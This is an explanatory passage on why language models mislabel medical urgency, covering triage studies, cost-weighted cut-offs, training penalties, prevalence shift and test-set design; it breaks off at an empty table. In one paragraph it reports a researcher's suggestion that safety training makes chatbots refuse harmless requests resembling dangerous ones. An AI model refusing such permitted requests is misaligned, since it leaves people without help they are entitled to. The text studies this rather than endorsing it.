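The models extracted the main risk factors from the vignettes almost perfectly. To find out where the errors arose, Ferreira Santos and colleagues put the extracted values into a spreadsheet that calculated SCORE2 and applied the cut-offs. For the 20 patients to whom the formula applied, this raised weighted kappa from 0.15–0.61, depending on the model, to 0.85–0.90. Most of the errors therefore came from the calculation or the choice of category.

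Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its own percentage in only 15 of 40 answers. Its percentages were too low on average, like those of the other models, but its categories were more often too high. It also wrongly classed the formula as not applicable to 55% of the patients who should have had a SCORE2 estimate. Those patients would then get a category without a calculation, which may be why its categories were too high when its percentages were not.

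A newer model made mostly downward errors on a simpler score. The revised Geneva score estimates the probability that a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A doctor adds up points for eight findings, such as recent surgery, coughing up blood or a fast heart rate. A total of 0 to 3 means low probability, 4 to 10 intermediate and 11 or more high. Only 384 combinations of findings are possible, so Heston and Hwang (2026) could test Claude Opus 4.8 on all of them for *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*. They ran the tests between June and August 2026 and did not name the score in the prompt.

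Heston and Hwang described each patient in two wordings that contained the same information. One stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and said that any unlisted finding was absent. They ran each wording twice, and the table combines the two runs.

| Wording | Category under the score | Answers | Called low | Called intermediate | Called high |
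|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present and absent findings | Intermediate | 312 | 194 | 117 | 1 |
| Present and absent findings | High | 434 | 105 | 148 | 181 |
| Present findings only | Intermediate | 312 | 83 | 194 | 35 |
| Present findings only | High | 434 | 6 | 162 | 266 |

More than half of the 384 combinations count as high probability, so the full set gives a model far more chances to err downward than upward. The intermediate combinations give a fairer comparison because a model can err in either direction. When the prompt listed absent findings, Claude Opus 4.8 rated 194 intermediate combinations low and one high. With the shorter wording, it still rated them too low more than twice as often as too high.

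Listing the absent findings also raised the share of high-probability profiles that the model rated low, the worst kind of error, from 1.4% to 24.2%.

Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce the scoring rule but often added the points incorrectly. When Heston and Hwang asked it to assign points to each finding, it gave exactly the published values all 20 times. It also named a Geneva score in about 91% of the answers in which it showed its reasoning. Among the answers that named a Geneva score and stated a total, the total was correct in 91.8% with the shorter wording but only 52.8% with the longer one. No finding subtracts points, so overlooking any finding that adds points makes the total too low, which may partly explain why the errors tended to be downward.

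Heston and Hwang think the listed absences were the most likely main cause of the difference between the wordings, but they did not separate their effect from that of prompt length. They also wrote the shorter wording only after seeing the downward errors, so the comparison needs to be repeated. If the difference holds up, it matters in practice because doctors' notes routinely record what a patient does not have. The study can't show whether the lower ratings would have harmed anyone, because the profiles were artificial and had no outcomes.

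### Collapse onto one label

Some models give most patients the same label, which produces errors in both directions. For example, in a test with equal numbers of patients at each ESI level, a model that answered "level 2" for everyone would under-triage every level 1 patient and over-triage everyone at levels 3, 4 and 5. Its answers would be one level too urgent on average, even though it would miss every patient who needs immediate lifesaving treatment.

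Real models have come partway to this extreme. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study mainly of gender bias, tested five models on about 9,400 vignettes built from American emergency department records. Gemini 3 Flash assigned level 1 to only 1.6% of cases, while hospital staff had assigned it to 16.8%. The model placed 78% of the true level 1 patients at level 2.

All five models assigned level 1 too rarely and level 2 too often. The most common error was a shift of one level toward level 2, so the same tendency can over-triage moderately ill patients and under-triage the sickest.

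Young and Matthews deliberately included extra level 1 patients, who make up only 5.9% of visits in the original records. With an ordinary mix of patients, the gap between 1.6% and 16.8% would be smaller, but the sickest patients would be about as likely to be placed at level 2. Some of these errors may have occurred because the vignettes left out patients' breathing and appearance, which often allow a nurse to recognise a level 1 patient.

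Missing information is a less likely explanation in *AcuityBench*, where physicians had agreed on a level from the same text. When they had to choose a letter, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B chose level C in most of their answers. They therefore made almost no errors on true level C cases, which is weak evidence of good judgement. Llama had the highest over-triage rate of the 12 models and also under-triaged 15.4% of all cases.

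ChatGPT Health showed a milder tendency to choose the middle of the scale and was most accurate at levels B and C. One of the paper's reviewers suggested in the published *Peer Review File* that this reflected the distribution of cases in the model's training data. That is plausible, but the test did not examine the training data.

The label a model favors can also change with the prompt. Young and Matthews tested a prompt that told the models to work step by step through the main complaint, the vital signs and the expected resources before choosing a level. Gemini 3 Flash went from almost never assigning level 1 to assigning it in 93% of cases, and its agreement with hospital staff (weighted kappa) fell from 0.598 to 0.006. Agreement also fell for the other four models, but less sharply. Young and Matthews think the models treated each risk factor they listed as a further reason for urgency.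 An error in extracting the level from these longer answers could produce a result similar to Gemini's, so the answers themselves should be checked.

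## How unequal error costs push labels upward

Missing an emergency is usually worse than sending a patient to hospital unnecessarily, so someone who wants to minimize harm may assign a higher risk level than the most likely one, even though the most likely level would be correct more often. Over-assignment can therefore occur even when risk estimates are accurate, and some of the over-triage by language models may arise this way.

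### The rule for two levels

Suppose that there are only two labels, "low" and "high", that a correct label costs nothing, and that a patient has probability *p* of being truly high-risk. A doctor who chooses "high" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of over-assignment. For "low", the expected cost is *p* × the cost of under-assignment. "High" is the cheaper label when

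*p* > cost of over-assignment ÷ (cost of over-assignment + cost of under-assignment)

If under-assignment is ten times as harmful as over-assignment, "high" is the better label for any patient whose chance of being high-risk is above 1/11, or 9.1%. Among 100 patients who each have a 10% chance, labeling everyone high produces 90 false alarms with a harm of 1 each, or 90 in total. Labeling everyone low produces 10 misses with a harm of 10 each, or 100 in total. Labeling everyone high therefore does less harm, even though the label is wrong for 90 of the patients.

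Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | Cut-off for "high" |
|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 5 : 1 | 16.7% |
| 10 : 1 | 9.1% |
| 100 : 1 | 1.0% |

Unequal error costs raise a label only when the patient's risk is uncertain. A patient who is certainly low-risk gets the low label at any cost ratio. A vague or incomplete description leaves more uncertainty, so unequal costs are more likely to raise the label.

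### Three levels

With more than two risk levels, each combination of true and assigned level needs its own cost. The costs below are invented, but they follow the usual view that a miss is worse than a false alarm and that a miss by two levels is worse than a miss by one.

| True level | Called low | Called medium | Called high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| High | 20 | 10 | 0 |

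Now take a patient with a 70% chance of being low-risk, a 20% chance of being medium-risk and a 10% chance of being high-risk. The expected cost of each label is:

- Low: 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.0
- Medium: 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.7
- High: 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6

"High" is the label with the lowest expected penalty for a patient who is probably low-risk. If such patients are all labeled "high", a confusion matrix would show nine out of ten as over-assignments, seven of them by two levels.

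With these penalties, "high" has the lowest expected penalty whenever the chance of high risk exceeds 1/11, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between low and medium. Even a patient who is 88% likely to be medium-risk gets the high label if the chance of high risk is 10%.

The result depends heavily on the numbers in the table. If the penalty for calling a high-risk patient medium were 8 instead of 10, "medium" would have the lowest expected penalty, at 1.5. Two hospitals could therefore label this patient differently even if both considered misses much worse than false alarms.

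### The costs implied by models' answers

Users rarely tell a chatbot how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary emergency visit, but its answers can imply a weighting. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated this weighting using 1,248 versions of the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. One vignette describes a 58-year-old former smoker who has passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. In one query, the model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, it gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency room now.

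The researchers then looked for the probability at which each model's answers switched from no to yes. A model that answers yes whenever its own probability estimate exceeds about 9% behaves as though a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The researchers tested two models each from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash), all at three levels of reasoning.

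When given no instructions about costs, the models made decisions that implied misses were worse than false alarms, by a moderate to large factor. A single cut-off for each model usually reproduced 80% to 100% of its decisions. The two-level rule therefore describes the models' behavior well, but this fit does not show that they calculate costs internally. The cost estimates also rely on the models' stated probabilities, which were mostly poorly calibrated. If a model gives a probability of 5% when the true risk is 20%, its referrals will look more cautious than they are.

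ChatGPT Health, which had missed about half of the emergencies, erred in the opposite direction. In Yamin and colleagues' main comparison, it sent about 10% of non-emergencies to the emergency department. The other models shown caught 94–100% of emergencies and sent 12–28% of non-emergencies. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals. But ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would allow at the same false-alarm rate, so a high cut-off for referral can't be the whole explanation. They also could not reproduce the product, whose hidden instructions OpenAI has not published.

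Unequal error costs could affect a model's labels through the prompt, explicit rewards or penalties in training, or general safety training. Researchers have tested costs stated in prompts and explicit penalties in training, but the role of general safety training is still conjecture.

### Prompts that put safety first

Yamin and colleagues also told the models how much worse one error was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The models generally recommended emergency care more often when the prompt gave more weight to misses and less often when it gave more weight to false alarms. Since the cases and the models stayed the same, this is good evidence that a prompt can move the cut-off.

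The models varied in how closely they followed the ratio stated in the prompt. GPT-5.4 followed it well even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models adjusted in the right direction but less than the ratio required, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when they answered without reasoning, and the weighting implied by their answers still favored safety even when the prompt made false alarms the worse error.

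Ordinary triage prompts rarely state the cost of errors as a number. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six models on sorting messages patients posted on a medical website into four levels, from self-care to emergency. The prompt told the models to choose the higher-risk label when uncertain between two adjacent levels. It also told them to judge each message by its most severe signal and to escalate more readily for infants, older people, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems.

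When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B made the same error, they usually rated the message too urgent. They gave the same label to 172 of the 300 test messages, and that label was wrong for about 75 of them. GPT-4o-mini rated only about 16 messages too low in the whole test, so both models must have rated at least about 59 of those 75 too high.

The instruction would produce that pattern, but Zhou and Li did not run the same models without it. The guideline for the human reviewers who assigned the reference labels also said to choose the higher level in ambiguous cases. If models and reviewers had applied the rule equally, it would have raised both sets of labels and added little to the measured over-triage.

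Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the human reviewers may not have applied the guideline equally. Claude, working from the guideline, placed 40% of 700 messages in the top two levels. In the 300-message test set, where two people had reviewed and corrected Claude's labels, 21% were in those levels. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets contain different messages from the same pool and the reviewers were not clinicians.

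A cautious instruction does not always raise the labels, as the mixed results from the Korean triage conversations and the suicide-forum posts show.

### Penalties and rewards in training

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of error costs in training. It describes a purpose-built classifier that combines vital signs and other structured data with the patient's main complaint, which it reads using BioClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical text. The classifier produces a probability for each of five urgency levels and cannot hold a conversation.

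During training, the system received a penalty for each wrong level, and the penalty grew with the distance from the correct level. Qiang and colleagues varied how much larger the penalty was when the assigned level was too low than when it was too high. The results below are for emergency visits from the MIMIC-IV database.

| Penalty ratio, too low : too high | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
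| 1 : 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 : 1 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 : 1 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

With equal penalties, over-triage and under-triage were almost equally common. At a penalty ratio of 5:1, over-triage was more than twice as common as under-triage. The total error rate barely changed, from 25.6% to 26.5%, so the unequal penalty mostly replaced under-triage with over-triage. The pattern was the same in a second hospital dataset.

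The trade-off also worsened as the ratio rose. Going from 1:1 to 3:1 reduced under-triage by 3.4 percentage points and increased over-triage by 2.5 points. Going from 3:1 to 5:1 reduced under-triage by only another 1.6 points and increased over-triage by another 3.4.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, used a similar idea for children's triage. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available language model, on records from a Korean children's emergency department. For each child in the training set, the model generated four candidate answers, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely.

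An exact match with the nurse's level earned the highest reward. Underestimating urgency reduced the reward more than overestimating it, and placing a child from the two most urgent levels in the two least urgent ones incurred an additional penalty. The researchers kept a modest penalty for over-triage so that the model would not learn to label every child urgent.

The test compared the trained model with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on 14,832 visits. Level 1 was the most urgent and level 5 the least.

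| Result | XGBoost | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| Too urgent | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| Not urgent enough | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| Level 1 or 2 children called level 4 or 5, as a share of all visits | 0.96% | 0.65% |
| Level 1 children correctly identified | 52.2% | 38.2% |
| Level 5 children correctly identified | 56.7% | 3.7% |

The language model over-triaged nearly twice as often as XGBoost and under-triaged slightly less often. It made fewer of the errors that carried the additional penalty, but it was worse at identifying the sickest children. This may be partly because labelling a level 1 child as level 2 or 3 did not trigger that penalty. A reward can therefore make a model more cautious on average without making it better at recognising the patients who need help first.

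Some misses had nothing to do with caution. The model placed four level 1 patients at level 4, and in one case it apparently read the abbreviation "DI" as diarrhoea when the nurse meant drug ingestion. A lower cut-off doesn't help much if the model has misread the main fact.

The comparison does not prove that the reward caused the over-triage, because XGBoost is a different kind of model, received only structured data and was trained with extra weight on rare levels. A more direct test would be to train the same language model with equal penalties for both errors, as Qiang and colleagues did with their classifier.

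Qwen3-8B also tended to assign urgent levels before this training. Its answers clustered at levels 2 and 3, although 44% of the children belonged at levels 4 or 5. The reward may therefore have preserved part of this tendency rather than created a new one.

In a further run, Lee and colleagues gave rare levels more weight in the training data and trained for twice as long. Over-triage rose again, and agreement with the nurses fell to 36.1%. The researchers think the reward and the new mix of cases together pushed the labels upward, but they changed the mix and the training time together, so the run can't separate the causes.

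### Safety training as a possible cause

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further to be helpful and to avoid harmful answers. If the people or programs judging its answers penalize a missed suicide risk more than an unnecessary referral, the model could learn a low cut-off for high-risk labels, even if no one specified how much worse the first error is than the second.

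Weilnhammer and colleagues offer this as one speculative explanation for the over-triage in their psychiatric test. They note that safety training can make chatbots refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. They also suggest that the original training text may contain many stories of people whose mental health gets worse. People who cope with low mood and keep routine appointments have less reason to write about it.

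Researchers could test the role of safety training by giving the same vignettes to a model before and after that training. Weilnhammer and colleagues could not do this with the commercial chatbots they tested because they had access only to the finished models.

Existing evidence gives limited support to the idea that safety training causes over-triage. Qwen3-8B-Base has not had the developer's conversational and safety training, so its tendency to choose levels 2 and 3 must have another source. However, that tendency could be a habit of picking certain numbers rather than caution about patients. Yamin and colleagues also found that a model's implied costs changed with the amount of reasoning it did, even though its training was the same. Safety training might still contribute to over-triage, but it evidently does not set a single cost ratio that a model applies everywhere.

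### The case for caution

Some developers want their models to over-triage. In *Digital First Responder* (2026), an article published by the operations research society INFORMS, Aaron Lai and Li-Lin Liang argue that underestimating risk can be fatal while overestimating it may only lead to additional tests, which they accept for the sake of safety. Lai's prototype, based on Google's medical model MedGemma 27B, assigned the exact ESI level in 56 of 100 textbook cases, under-triaged two and over-triaged the other 42.

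Under-triage delays care for some patients. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 people with a bleed around the brain, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack. Staff had under-triaged one-third of them. Under-triaged patients with a brain bleed waited an estimated 33 minutes longer for drugs to lower their blood pressure, if they received such drugs, and about 8 minutes longer for transfer or admission. Staff ordered their brain scans only 2.4 minutes later, a delay that may not matter clinically. For heart attacks, under-triage was not significantly associated with delay.

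Trauma systems accept over-triage as a matter of policy. The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping under-triage at or below 5% and suggests that over-triage of up to 35% may be acceptable, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*. The College's 2006 guidance had allowed up to 50%. There is still no universal agreement on the acceptable rate. These limits concern which injured patients go to a trauma centre or get a trauma team, so they don't translate directly to a chatbot.

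Figures from a Swiss trauma centre show how to judge whether a precaution is worthwhile. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* estimates what would happen if the hospital stopped using the type of accident alone as a reason to call the trauma team for car and truck passengers. The change would avoid 257 unnecessary calls and under-triage eight more patients, or about 32 avoided calls for each additional miss. Calling the team for that reason is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary call.

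The hospital also called the team for patients who scored below 14 on a standard scale of consciousness. Lowering that limit to 9 would avoid 28 unnecessary calls but under-triage nine more patients, or about three avoided calls per miss. If one miss is as bad as 10 unnecessary calls, the hospital should keep the limit of 14 but drop the rule about passengers, which a "better safe than sorry" policy would also keep.

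Human triage can also be very cautious. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* reports that staff over-triaged 57.1% of 74,564 behavioral health visits and under-triaged 8.5%. This makes similar behavior from a model less surprising, but it doesn't show that the staff struck the right balance between the two errors.

### The case against

When beds are scarce, an unnecessary "high" label can put a patient with a minor problem ahead of someone sicker. Lee and colleagues warn that their model could send many children to areas meant for more urgent cases, adding to crowding and staff workload. Only 29% of the children it placed at level 2 belonged there, so the label would give a nurse little help in deciding whom to see next.

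Crowding changes the cost ratio because a false alarm in a full department delays someone else. Suppose a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1 on a quiet night, which gives a cut-off of 1/11, or 9.1%. If a false alarm costs 4 when the department is full, the cut-off should rise to 4/14, or 28.6%. A chatbot that doesn't know how busy the local hospital is can't make this adjustment. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right everywhere, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably prefer different ones.

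There is little evidence that over-triage by AI causes harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found over-triage rates of 8% to 29% and no reports of serious adverse events attributed to AI triage. In one of the included studies, 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice, but only ten assessments were over-triaged. In another, 53% of patients whom the tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Unnecessary visits may therefore be less common than over-triage rates suggest, but some patients who need emergency care may also not be going.

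People who repeatedly receive false alarms may also stop trusting the advice. Weilnhammer and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. It is also unknown how many unnecessary tests chatbots cause or how long they delay care for sicker patients.

Some of the over-triage in the psychiatric test appears not to have prevented missed emergencies. Some chatbots had few misses with relatively little over-triage, and changing the cut-offs after the test improved accuracy without causing more misses. The most common error was over-triaging level B cases, nearly always to level C, which doesn't send anyone to an emergency department. The only reason to move a patient from B to C is to avoid making a true level C patient wait up to a week, and the harm from that wait may be too small to justify over-triaging most level B cases.

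## How label distributions create and hide over-assignment

A doctor in a trauma centre and a doctor in a village surgery can reasonably disagree about how dangerous the same description of chest pain is, because they see different patients. A language model also learns from a particular mix of cases, and if severe cases were common in that mix, it may overstate risk in a population where most cases are mild. The mix of cases in a test can also make random errors look like over-assignment or hide real over-assignment.

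### Prior odds and the evidence in a case

Bayes' rule describes how a risk estimate should combine prevalence with the facts of a case. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after reading the case = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the patient's findings are among high-risk patients as among everyone else. Suppose the ratio is four. If half of all patients are high-risk, the findings raise the odds of high risk from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If only 5% are high-risk, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. A model that was trained in the first setting and still outputs 80% in the second overstates the risk more than fourfold, even though it weighs the findings correctly.

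*Shift Happens* (2021) uses the term "prior probability shift" for cases where the prevalence of each risk level changes but patients at a given level look the same as before.

A model that overestimates how common severe cases are can assign the same labels as one that weights misses more heavily than false alarms, so someone who sees only the labels can't tell which is happening. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for a high-risk label should be a predicted probability of 9.1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to get the effect of such a cut-off by changing the training data instead. For this ratio, one would discard nine-tenths of the low-risk examples, which makes high-risk cases more common in the data, and leave the classifier's cut-off at 50%.

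### Correcting for a different prevalence

If the old and new prevalence of each level are known, the correction multiplies the level's probability by its new prevalence divided by its old prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives this correction for any number of levels, and Elkan derives the version for two.

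In the invented example below, a model learned from equal numbers of patients at levels A to D. It now serves a population in which 50% are at level A, 30% at B, 15% at C and 5% at D.

| Level | Model's probability | New ÷ old prevalence | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2.0 | 23.8% |
| B | 30% | 1.2 | 42.9% |
| C | 40% | 0.6 | 28.6% |
| D | 20% | 0.2 | 4.8% |

The most likely level changes from C to B, and the chance of an emergency drops from 20% to 4.8%. This is below the 9.1% cut-off, so even someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would no longer send this patient to the emergency department.

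Often nobody knows the new prevalence, and Saerens and colleagues compare two ways to estimate it. One counts how often the classifier assigns each label to the new patients, then uses its confusion matrix to solve for the mix of true levels that would produce those counts. The other, an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, starts from the old prevalence and corrects every new patient's probabilities. It then averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate of the prevalence, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

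To test both methods, they trained small neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes and applied them to medical data in which the rarer class made up 20%. The EM correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% on diabetes data and from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver data. On breast cancer data, accuracy rose only from 91.3% to 92.0%, probably because the measurements were informative enough that the prior hardly mattered. The estimated prevalence can also remain too close to the training prevalence. On artificial data with a true prevalence of 10%, networks trained on equal classes gave estimates of 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix.

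*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes these two approaches as the state of the art for correcting a trained classifier. It adds that EM is guaranteed to reach the true prevalence only if the classifier is completely calibrated.

Language models rarely meet these conditions. Many return only a letter, and the probabilities they do state are often poorly calibrated. Level B patients who write to a chatbot at night may also differ from level B patients in a clinic. Finally, the "old prevalence" of a general-purpose model is unknown because the model never had a training set of labelled patients in the usual sense.

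Researchers can estimate a model's implicit prior by giving it an input with no content and recording the probability it assigns to each label. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the model's later probabilities by these values. For triage, the input could be a blank vignette. A model can favor a label merely because the word is common, so the result would need careful interpretation. The paper gives the example of a model that leans toward "good" over "atrocious" when it classifies opinions.

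### The mix of levels in training data

Solid evidence from conventional classifiers, such as those Saerens and colleagues tested, shows that the mix of labels in the training data shifts the labels a classifier assigns. This shift can also produce too few high-risk labels. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, a standard decision-tree method often prunes the tree until it gives every case the common label. If most patients were mild cases, that tree would label every emergency as mild.

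The evidence is much weaker for language models in triage. In the Korean study of children's triage, over-triage rose when the researchers gave rare levels more weight, but they also doubled the training time. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 245 handbook vignettes and 117,247 children's visits that nurses had labelled. The trained versions' labels differed from the nurses' substantially less often than the untrained model's did. But a model trained on that many records learns a hospital's habits, vocabulary and local rules as well as its mix of levels, so the improvement can't be credited to the mix.

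Given raw triage notes, their untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, over-triaged 53.4% of cases and under-triaged 6.0%. Given short summaries instead, it over-triaged 31.0% and under-triaged 20.7%. By Bayes' rule, a model that extracts less information from a messy note would rely more on its prior, which may explain the difference. This is a guess, and the summaries may simply have left out alarming details.

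Claims about what general-purpose models learn from their original training text are also conjecture. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that this text contains too many stories of worsening mental illness, which would give models a prior toward severity, but they did not test this.

A severe prior also fails to explain some known errors. It should make a model use the top level too often, but all five models that Young and Matthews tested used it too rarely. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o also used it too rarely on American emergency records. A severe prior could explain at most why models overrate mild patients, so something else must cause them to underuse the top level.

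None of these studies ran the cleaner experiment, which would train two copies of the same language model on records from one hospital, one with the natural mix of risk levels and the other with equal numbers of each, and leave everything else unchanged.

### The mix of examples in a prompt

Prompts often include a few solved cases, and their labels can unintentionally imply how common each risk level is. For example, four cases that are all emergencies might suggest that emergencies are common.

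Controlled tests of this idea come mostly from outside medicine. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a model that graded answers to questions about videos as "yes" or "no". The prompt contained four graded examples, of which one, two or three were marked "yes", in a fixed order to rule out order effects. The researchers concluded that the bias is directional and not symmetric. If the same is true of triage, adding mild examples might not undo the effect of severe ones. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), where models predicted people's survey answers, changing the balance of the examples cut accuracy by 24.6 percentage points.

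A single example in the prompt can skew which labels a model assigns. *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (2025) gave Llama-2-13B one solved case and asked it to classify interactions between drugs. With one choice of example, the model got 100% of the "mechanism" class right and almost nothing else. With another, it got 91.4% of the "effect" class right and 0.3% of the "mechanism" class. With each of the three examples in the published breakdown, it failed to recognise any of the negative cases (drug pairs with no interaction). Llama-2 is several generations old, and newer models may be less sensitive to the choice of example.

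The closest clinical evidence concerns predictions of death in hospital. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) reports that giving models example patients made them more certain overall, sometimes wrongly. When the examples included patients who had died, a model could assign a near-certain risk of death to new patients who resembled them. Calibration was best when 50 examples were combined with an explicit instruction on how to reason about the data. The examples caused over-assignment, but the models seem to have copied a pattern in particular patients rather than misjudged the overall death rate.

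Lee, Shang and colleagues added 40 fixed triage examples to GPT-4o's prompt, and its agreement with the reference labels barely changed. On the American records, weighted kappa went from 0.562 to 0.546. When they instead used the 40 past patients most similar to each new one, kappa rose to 0.654 on the American records and from 0.599 to 0.667 on the Korean records. Similar patients provide both useful clinical detail and a local sample of triage levels, so the gain can't be attributed to either one. The published scores don't separate over-triage from under-triage.

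The longer prompt in the Korean triage conversations contained one example for each of the five levels, as if they were equally common. With this prompt, over-triage rose in two models and fell in three. A prompt's label mix can clearly change a model's answers in some tasks, but there is no good evidence yet that severe examples regularly cause over-triage.

### When guessing looks like over-assignment

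A model can show a large average error toward urgency without any tendency to be cautious. Take the population with 50% of patients at level A, 30% at B, 15% at C and 5% at D, and score the levels from 1 to 4. The average true level is

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.75

A program that picks one of the four letters at random assigns an average level of 2.5. Its mean directed error is +0.75, larger than that of any chatbot in the psychiatric test. It over-triages 56% of patients and under-triages 19%.

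This happens because half of these patients are at the bottom of the scale, where every mistake is upward. The effect is proportional to the share of patients labeled at random, so a model that labels 60% of patients correctly and the rest at random would have a mean directed error of +0.30.

The mean directed error is the average assigned level minus the average true level, so it depends on how often a model uses each label, not on which patients receive it. A program that assigned labels at random in the proportions 50/30/15/5 would have a mean directed error of zero in this population, yet it would mislabel about 63.5% of patients.

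The psychiatric test avoids this problem because its levels are equally common, which is rarely true in hospital records. An average error from hospital records is hard to interpret without the average error that guessing would produce for the same patients.

### The same chatbots in a milder population

The published psychiatric error rates let us estimate how well the chatbots would appear to perform with a different mix of patients, provided we know how often they gave the emergency label to patients at each level.

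The chatbots labeled 94.4% of level D cases as emergencies. They did the same for 47.6% of level C cases, which equals the over-triage rate for that level because emergency is the only level above C. They over-triaged 80.4% of level B cases and under-triaged none, so the average error across level B cases would have been 0.804 levels if every error had been by one level. Weilnhammer and colleagues report 0.86, which means that roughly 5.6% of level B cases were labeled D, two levels too high. For level A, the reconstruction assumes no three-level errors, and therefore no emergency labels.

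The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients, first with equal levels and then with the milder mix.

| True level | Equal levels: patients | Equal levels: called emergencies | Milder mix: patients | Milder mix: called emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 250 | 14 | 300 | 17 |
| C | 250 | 119 | 150 | 71 |
| D | 250 | 236 | 50 | 47 |
| Total | 1,000 | 369 | 1,000 | 135 |

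When the levels are equally common, 36.9% of patients receive the emergency label and 64% of those are true emergencies. With the milder mix, 13.5% receive it and only 35% of those are true emergencies. The chatbots still recognise 94.4% of emergencies, but the milder mix contains fewer of them, and other patients are still mislabelled as emergencies. Most of these errors, 71 of 88, involve patients at level C, who did need to be seen within two days.

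People often misread figures like these. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening, in which a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Even physicians mistake the 80% for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

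Other measures change with the mix too. The next table adds an invented severe population, with 5% of patients at level A, 15% at B, 30% at C and 50% at D.

| Measure | Equal levels | Mostly mild | Mostly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 53.2% | 41.5% | 68.2% |
| Too urgent | 45.5% | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| Mean directed error | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.27 |
| Mean directed error from random guessing | 0 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
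| Emergency labels that are correct | 64% | 35% | 76% |

The chatbots' behavior at each level is identical in all three columns, yet the over-triage rate is twice as high in the mild population as in the severe one. In the mild population, the chatbots' average error is also smaller than a guesser's, so someone who saw only that column could mistake a real tendency for noise.

These estimates are for invented populations. They assume that errors on real patients at a given level would match those on the vignettes, but real level B patients may well be easier or harder to recognise.

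### Test sets with many emergencies

Researchers have good reason to fill a test with emergencies, because missing one is the most dangerous error and a natural sample might contain only a few. The overall score then provides little information about how well the model labels mild patients.

For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes about problems such as testicular torsion and blocked kidneys. On 15 August 2026 they entered each vignette three times, in Chinese, into the web versions of six models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, Kimi 3.0 and Ant Afu. The models received no instructions and replied in ordinary sentences. Two urologists sorted the replies into three levels.

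Half of the vignettes needed immediate emergency care. Cai and colleagues point out that a program that always answered "emergency" would score 50% and miss no emergencies, but it would wrongly send the other 25 patients to hospital. The six models had an overall accuracy of 89.1%, but the results differ by level. The split of the non-emergency vignettes below follows from the published percentages.

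| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct answers: lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
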